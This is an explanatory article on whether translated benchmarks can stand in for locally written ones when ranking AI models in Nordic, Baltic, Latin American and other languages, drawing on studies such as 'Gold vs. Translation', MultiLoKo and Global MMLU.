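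The guidelines also allow at most three contributors per country and language, so two or three people's interests, and how hard they tried to write difficult questions, can shift a whole country's score. Brazil's relative score differs between two benchmarks whose questions came from different sources. On the English versions of the CVQA questions, all three models that Zhao and colleagues tested scored 6 to 12 points higher on Brazil than on the Spanish-speaking countries. In LatamQA's English version, which a language model wrote from Wikipedia, the nine models scored between 5.4 points lower and 1.7 points higher on Brazil than on Spanish-speaking Latin America. The two studies tested different models, and one of them used pictures, but the difference in who wrote the questions could produce this result by itself.

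BLEnD-Vis controls for much of this by using the same templates for every region. The answers still differ in difficulty, because a favourite sport shared by half the world is easier to guess than one found only in Assam. Questions drawn from Wikipedia can differ in the same way. If its articles on Spain cover better-known people and places than its articles on Honduras, the questions about Spain will be easier, and LatamQA has no human scores that would show this.

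### Which model looks better in which country

Comparing two models on the same country's questions avoids most of these problems, as it did for GPT-4o and Claude on JMMMU. If the gap between the models stays the same across countries, one country's test is a reasonable substitute for another's.

In LatamQA, the ranking of models changes with the region. On the Spanish-language questions about Spain, GPT-4.1 mini has the highest score of any model (88.0%), and Mistral-large is close behind (87.6%). On the questions about Latin America, Mistral-large leads by 3.9 points, far more than chance would produce with this many questions. A developer in Lima who relied on the questions about Spain would have no reason to prefer Mistral-large.

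Kawasaki's scores for GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a small model from Google, show a similar change between individual countries.

| Country | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 0.498 | 0.503 |
| Mexico | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Argentina | 0.456 | 0.456 |
| Colombia | 0.299 | 0.370 |
| Cuba | 0.323 | 0.269 |
| Puerto Rico | 0.336 | 0.264 |

Gemini and GPT-4o are equally good on the three countries with the most web text. Gemini is clearly ahead on Colombia, and GPT-4o on Cuba and Puerto Rico. Each country has about 790 questions, so gaps of 0.05 to 0.07 are probably too large to be due to chance, although these three are the most striking of 21 countries. The scores measure only which words a model associates with a country. No one has yet published an equivalent test for pictures with enough photographs from each Spanish-speaking country to tell two similar models apart.

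## Translated and local tests compared in five Nordic and Baltic languages

The shortage of large local tests is also a good reason to use translated ones. Someone choosing a model for Lithuanian users mainly needs to know which models are better, and a translated test with proxy validity can show this even if it contains nothing about Lithuania.

A translated test is likely to be a valid proxy for a local one if skill is mostly general, so that a model that knows more about chemistry and English history also tends to know more about Vilnius. In that case, a large translated test could even be the better guide, because a small local test would add more noise than information. A model's score on 224 local questions has a standard error of up to 3.3 points, compared with at most 0.9 on 2,800 translated questions.

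JMMMU gives one reason for doubt, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were level on its translated questions but far apart on those written originally in Japanese. The most direct test of the claim uses only text. *Gold vs. Translation*, published in October 2026, tested 29 open-weight models on machine-translated questions from MMLU, an English exam benchmark with 57 subjects (not to be confused with MMMU, which includes images). Several of the researchers who measured translation errors, including Klaudia-Doris Thellmann, worked on it. The same models also took local tests in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian, giving seven pairings of a local test with the translated MMLU in the same language.

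### Counting the pairs that change places

The team measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau, which compares models two at a time. The 29 models form 29 × 28 / 2 = 406 pairs. A pair is concordant if the same model ranks higher on both tests, and discordant otherwise. Tau is (*C* − *D*) / 406, where *C* and *D* are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs. It is 1 when the rankings are identical, 0 when half the pairs disagree, and −1 when one ranking reverses the other.

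Without ties, *C* and *D* add up to 406, so *D* = 406 × (1 − tau) / 2. At a tau of 0.89, the two tests rank about 22 pairs in opposite orders, and at 0.51, about 99. These counts are approximate because the team used a version of tau that adjusts for ties.

| Local test | Culture-specific questions | Tau | Pairs in opposite order | Models in both top fives | Models in both top threes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
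| Skolprov (Swedish) | 14% | 0.89 | 22 | 5 | 1 |
| Exam-ET (Estonian) | 45% | 0.88 | 24 | 5 | 2 |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | 69% | 0.87 | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian) | 86% | 0.85 | 30 | 4 | 1 |
| DanishCitizenTest | 95% | 0.82 | 37 | 3 | 1 |
| INCLUDE (Estonian) | 17% | 0.72 | 57 | 3 | 2 |
| SwedishFacts | 98% | 0.51 | 99 | 3 | 1 |

Skolprov combines Sweden's university entrance exam with licensing exams for health professions. Exam-ET comes from Estonian school exams, and INCLUDE is a multilingual collection of local exams. The Norwegian questions come from quizzes by NRK, the public broadcaster, and the Danish ones come from the official tests for citizenship and residence permits. SwedishFacts contains questions about Swedish public figures and sports events.

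Five of the seven values are above 0.8, which supports the use of translated tests, but agreement is weaker at the top of the ranking. Skolprov and the translated MMLU have the same five models at the top, but only one model is in both top threes. Given the same top five, that is the smallest overlap possible, ties aside. The leading models may be too close together for Skolprov to rank reliably, since a strong model's score on its 545 questions has a standard error of roughly 1.5 to 2 points. Either way, a developer could use the translated test to draw up a shortlist of five models but not to pick the best of them.

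### Strong models do well on everything

Tau can also be high even if the translated test gives no useful information about the local one. The 29 models range from 360 million to 123 billion parameters and fall into four size groups of seven or eight. Of the 406 pairs, 315 pair models from different groups, which almost any test will rank by size. If two tests agreed on all 315 of these pairs and, by chance, on only half of the other 91, tau would still be about 0.78.

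The team therefore asked whether the translated score helps to predict the local one once a model's size and its command of the language are known. They measured language ability with Belebele, a reading-comprehension test with parallel versions in 122 language varieties. For each pairing, they first fitted this equation to the 29 models:

local score = *a* + *b* × log(size) + *c* × Belebele score

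They then added the translated MMLU score as a third predictor and checked how much the fit improved. In effect, they compared models of similar size that read Swedish about equally well, to see whether those that do better on the translated MMLU also do better on the Swedish exams.

The table shows how much of the variation in the local scores each equation explains. Size and reading leave some of that variation unexplained, and the fourth column gives the share of this remainder that the translated MMLU accounts for. It is calculated from the team's partial correlations.

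| Local test | Size and reading | With translated MMLU | Share of remainder explained | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish) | 85.6% | 98.4% | 89% | robust |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | 89.0% | 96.5% | 69% | robust |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian) | 93.4% | 97.5% | 62% | robust |
| Exam-ET (Estonian) | 95.4% | 97.9% | 53% | robust |
| INCLUDE (Estonian) | 81.8% | 87.7% | 32% | marginal |
| DanishCitizenTest | 95.1% | 96.0% | 18% | marginal |
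| SwedishFacts | 35.3% | 38.8% | 5% | null |

A pairing counted as robust if the improvement was statistically significant and passed two further checks. The effect of the translated score had to stay clearly above zero when the team redrew the sample of models 5,000 times, and it had to remain significant whichever of the 17 model families they left out. Marginal pairings were significant overall but failed at least one of these further checks. The Danish result, for example, lost significance when any one of the Cohere, Llama or Qwen families was left out.

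The four robust results are good evidence for the defence, because general strength alone can't easily explain them. The tests still aren't interchangeable, since the top three models change from one test to another. With only 29 models and three heavily overlapping predictors, the exact size of each effect is uncertain.

The marginal Danish result is weaker evidence against translated tests than the word "marginal" suggests. Model size and Belebele, which is itself translated from English, already explain 95% of the differences in models' scores on the citizenship test, so the translated MMLU had little left to explain. These results are fairly encouraging about whether translated tests in general can predict Danish scores, although much of that 95% again reflects the huge range of model sizes.

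The team also repeated the analysis with each model's English MMLU score as an extra control, in case the translated version only measured familiarity with MMLU's content. Six pairings remained significant, including the Danish one, where the effect became stronger. SwedishFacts was still not significant, but its estimated effect was now above zero in at least 95% of the redrawn samples. Any link is therefore weak or hard to detect with 29 models, but a small one may exist.

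### Cultural content did not decide the outcome

The translated MMLU and the Norwegian quiz rank models similarly (tau 0.85, a robust result), although about 86% of the quiz's questions are culture-specific. If local content were the problem, agreement should be lowest on the tests with the most culture-specific questions. With the models ranked separately on each kind of question in both tests, the rankings matched better on the culture-specific questions (0.88) than on the culture-agnostic ones (0.82). General knowledge probably helps with this quiz, which covers geography, language and current affairs as well as Norwegian culture.

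The Estonian part of INCLUDE is an exception in the other direction. Only 17% of its questions are culture-specific, but its tau is 0.72. It has just 224 questions, so noise in the local scores probably explains some of the disagreement, as the team suggests.

GPT-5.2 assigned these labels. On 500 questions the team checked, the labels matched the majority view of three native speakers per language 90.6% of the time. GPT-5.2 labeled 35 culture-agnostic questions culture-specific and made the opposite mistake 12 times. It did worst in Norwegian, so the 86% is probably somewhat too high, but not by enough to change the conclusion. The regression uses total scores, so it does not depend on the labels.

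The team's explanation is that a translated test works when its subjects overlap with those of the local test. Skolprov fits this explanation well. Of its 545 questions, 340 come from licensing exams for physicians, dentists, audiologists and pharmacists, and another 125 from a mathematics and physics test. MMLU covers the same material, and medicine differs little between Sweden and the United States. The Korean licensing exams fit it too, with similar translated and local scores in medicine but very different ones in law. Skolprov includes no law exam, so its 0.89 is little evidence of how well a translated test would rank models for Swedish legal work.

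Swedish is no longer much of an obstacle for strong models in subjects like these. *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English-Swedish Medical Question Answering* (2026) compares accuracy on medical questions in English and in Swedish translation. With step-by-step reasoning, no model lost more than 2.7 points in Swedish, and GPT-5.4 lost 0.3. Models that answered directly lost between 3.0 and 12.4 points, and the smallest model lost the most. A translated medical exam therefore tests small models partly on their Swedish, while it tests large models almost entirely on medicine.

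The overlap explanation is plausible, but seven pairings are too few to establish it. The team plotted how much the translated score added against the share of culture-specific questions, and the downward trend was not statistically significant even among the six multiple-choice tests.

### Why SwedishFacts is hard to interpret

SwedishFacts is the strongest evidence for the critics, but it differs from the other local tests in both content and format. It has the most local content, and it is the only one that requires models to supply the answer themselves. The translated MMLU is multiple choice.

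Two student assistants wrote the questions in *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge* (Kunz, 2025), most of them about guests on a long-running Swedish radio programme and the rest about sports events. The questions include which brand of bicycle Stig Johansson rides at Vätternrundan, a Swedish cycling event (Husqvarna), and in which singing competition the singer Tusse represented Sweden (Eurovision). None of the nine models that Kunz tested got more than about a quarter of the questions right.

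Kunz's results suggest why a translated test would rank models differently from a local one. EuroLLM 9B, a model built for European languages, scored 23.1% in Swedish, close to the 25.0% scored by Google's Gemma 3 27B, a model three times its size. Kunz also compared Llama 3 8B with a version that AI Sweden had trained further on Swedish, Norwegian and Danish text. The further-trained version gained 134 correct answers and lost 92, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The gains were mainly on questions about people little known abroad, such as Swedish television presenters. MMLU has no questions about these presenters, so a translated MMLU score would not reflect this gain.

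The scoring method could also have changed the order. Kunz counted an answer as correct if it contained the words of the reference answer, which favours models that write a lot. When asked about Sven-Göran Eriksson's occupation, Llama 3 8B correctly called him a football coach and received full credit, even though it got some of the teams he had managed wrong. The smallest models scored so low (1.9% for Gemma 3 270M and 5.9% for the 1B version) that their order must be partly luck.

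TaiwanVQA showed that removing answer options can reverse the ranking of two models on the same questions, so the format alone could explain some of the disagreement. Turning the SwedishFacts questions into multiple choice would show how much. If tau stayed near 0.5, Swedish content would be the likely cause.

### American questions in translation

A translated test has cultural content from the country where its questions were written. In *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024), 200 annotators reviewed 2,850 English MMLU questions, 50 from each subject, with at least three annotators per question. They judged that 28% need knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions tied to a region, 64.5% concern North America and 20.4% Europe. Of the questions tied to Western culture, about three quarters require knowledge of the United States.

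Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models on the culture-specific questions, the culture-agnostic questions, and all questions together. In the culture-agnostic ranking, an average of 3.4 models per language changed position relative to the ranking on all questions, by a total of 3.7 places. In the culture-specific ranking, 5.7 models changed position, by a total of 7.3 places. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that translated MMLU distorts rankings.

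Some of the difference arises because culture-agnostic questions make up 72% of the whole set, so a ranking based on them will resemble the overall one. The two kinds of question also cover different subjects. Humanities make up 56% of the culture-specific questions and 10% of the culture-agnostic ones, while science, technology and mathematics make up 3% and 45%, respectively. A model that is better at history than at physics will therefore move up on the culture-specific questions even if it knows no more about any particular culture. The total difference of 7.3 places also averages only about half a place for each of the 14 models. When *Gold vs. Translation* drew equal numbers of both kinds of question from the translated MMLU, the two rankings agreed closely, with tau between 0.91 and 0.94.

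The result is also weak evidence about local knowledge, because a question about American government is both culture-specific and foreign to a Swedish user. Singh and colleagues showed that MMLU rewards knowledge of the United States, but they did not compare it with tests written in the 41 other languages.

### Local questions in 31 languages

*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) is a benchmark designed to compare translated and local tests. It has 500 questions in each of 31 languages, including Swedish. Native speakers wrote them about topics from the most visited Wikipedia pages in their language, after annotators had removed topics known worldwide. Human translators also put the 500 English questions into the other 30 languages. Each of these therefore has a local set and a translated set. Both sets were made with the same procedure and ask for short written answers.

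Hupkes and Bogoychev tested 11 models on half of the questions. The models ranked in the same order on the local and the translated questions. Every model's average score was between 2% and 34% lower with machine translation than with human translation, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Only neighbouring models with statistically indistinguishable scores swapped places.

This strongly supports the defence, but the ranking uses each model's average over many languages, and the differences within single languages were large. GPT-4o's scores on the two sets differed by up to 22 points in one direction and 14 in the other. With 250 questions per set, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 4 points, so chance would produce a few gaps of 8 or 9 points among 30 languages, but not a gap of 22.

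Averages hide these differences because an overestimate in one language offsets an underestimate in another. The ranking for Swedish can change even when the average ranking doesn't, which matters to someone in Stockholm but may not matter to a company that serves 30 countries. The three leading models also averaged between 34.0% and 34.4%, so their order on either set was largely due to chance.

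MultiLoKo compares two sets of open-ended questions and finds no change in the ranking, while SwedishFacts compares an open-ended test with a multiple-choice one and finds a large change. The difference in format may help explain the SwedishFacts result, although MultiLoKo's average over many languages can't show whether it does for Swedish.

### Agreement with people's preferences

A local exam is only a stand-in for what users want. In *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ranked 30 models on several tests and compared each ranking with the one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two answers side by side and vote for the better one. The table shows the rank correlations for Chinese, where 1 means that the test and the voters ranked the models in the same order.

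| Chinese test | Origin | Correlation with voters |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM (mathematics) | translated | 0.855 |
| ARC (science questions) | translated | 0.818 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | local | 0.682 |
| Global-MMLU | translated by people | 0.487 |
| MMLU | machine-translated | 0.473 |

CMMLU, a collection of questions from real Chinese exams, matched voters better than either translation of MMLU. Wu and colleagues conclude that local benchmarks are crucial. But the two tests that matched voters best were both translations, so a test's local origin seems to matter less than what it measures. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning tasks lose little in translation.

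The comparison between CMMLU and MMLU is also uncertain. With 30 models, correlations of 0.68 and 0.47 differ by only a little more than one standard error if treated as independent. Using the same models for both tests makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the gap could still be due to chance. Wu and colleagues made the comparison only in Chinese. Chatbot Arena's voters are also not typical users, and they may reward a pleasant style as well as knowledge. The result still fits the Nordic and Baltic findings, because translated MMLU can predict local exam scores quite well but predict poorly which answers people prefer.

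### What carries over to pictures

No published study seems to repeat the *Gold vs. Translation* design with images, using dozens of models, paired translated and local tests, and a control for general strength. The nearest evidence comes from work with other aims. On JMMMU, the rank correlation between 14 models' scores on translated and newly written Japanese questions was about 0.6. Scores on VisTW's exam questions correlated only roughly with scores on MMMU.

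*The Breeze 2 Herd of Models* (2025) reports the scores of four models on English MMMU and on TMMBench, a set of picture questions about Taiwan.

| Model | MMMU | TMMBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 59.4 | 55.5 |
| Breeze2 8B | 43.2 | 45.2 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 41.7 | 42.4 |
| Breeze2 3B | 38.2 | 41.7 |

The four models rank in the same order on both tests, so tau is 1. But with only four models, two unrelated rankings would be identical one time in 24. The Breeze2 models also come from the developers of TMMBench. The English test is the original, so the table doesn't test translation.

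A low tau between a translated and a local picture test would not by itself show that the translation was at fault. Tam and colleagues compared the two parts of VisTW, both of which come from Taiwan, and found a tau of 0.61 between models' scores on the exam questions and on the photographs. This means that about a fifth of all pairs of models are ranked differently by the two parts, far more than between the Swedish exams and the translated MMLU. DeepSeek-VL2 Small, for example, scored 31.8% on the exam questions but 0.51 out of 10 on the photographs, because it mostly drew boxes around objects instead of answering. A fair repeat of the comparison with images would have to use the same answer format in both tests.

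The text-only result probably carries over to exam subjects whose pictures, such as circuit diagrams and X-rays, look the same everywhere apart from their labels. In these subjects, translated and local tests would probably rank models much alike, as they did on Skolprov.

However, models may rank differently on image questions than on text questions. *Kaleidoscope* (Salazar, Fernández Burda and colleagues, 2025) collected 20,911 exam questions in 18 languages, all in their original wording, and 55% of them require an image. GPT-4o scored 21.6 points lower on the image questions than on the text-only ones, while the small open model Molmo scored 3.7 points lower. A weak model's score has less room to fall, but a lead on text can still shrink considerably when questions depend on a picture. A text-only study can't show which models this affects most.

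*Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (2026) tests models on science and mathematics questions machine-translated into six Indian languages, but leaves the English text in the pictures unchanged. In 29.7% of the questions, an important word also appears as an English label in the picture. These labels could help a model that relies on the English, or hurt one that has to match a translated term to an English label. If models differ in how well they handle the labels, their ranking can change for reasons unrelated to India or its languages.

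*Lost in Translation* (2026) introduces a translated picture test of how well models judge other models' answers, with more than 60,000 items in 25 languages. The test has no locally written counterpart, so it can't show whether translated tests can stand in for local ones. Kaleidoscope has local questions but no translated set to compare them with. Its Lithuanian part has 340 image questions, more than the 224 Estonian questions that gave such an uncertain result in *Gold vs. Translation*, but fewer than any other local test in that study.
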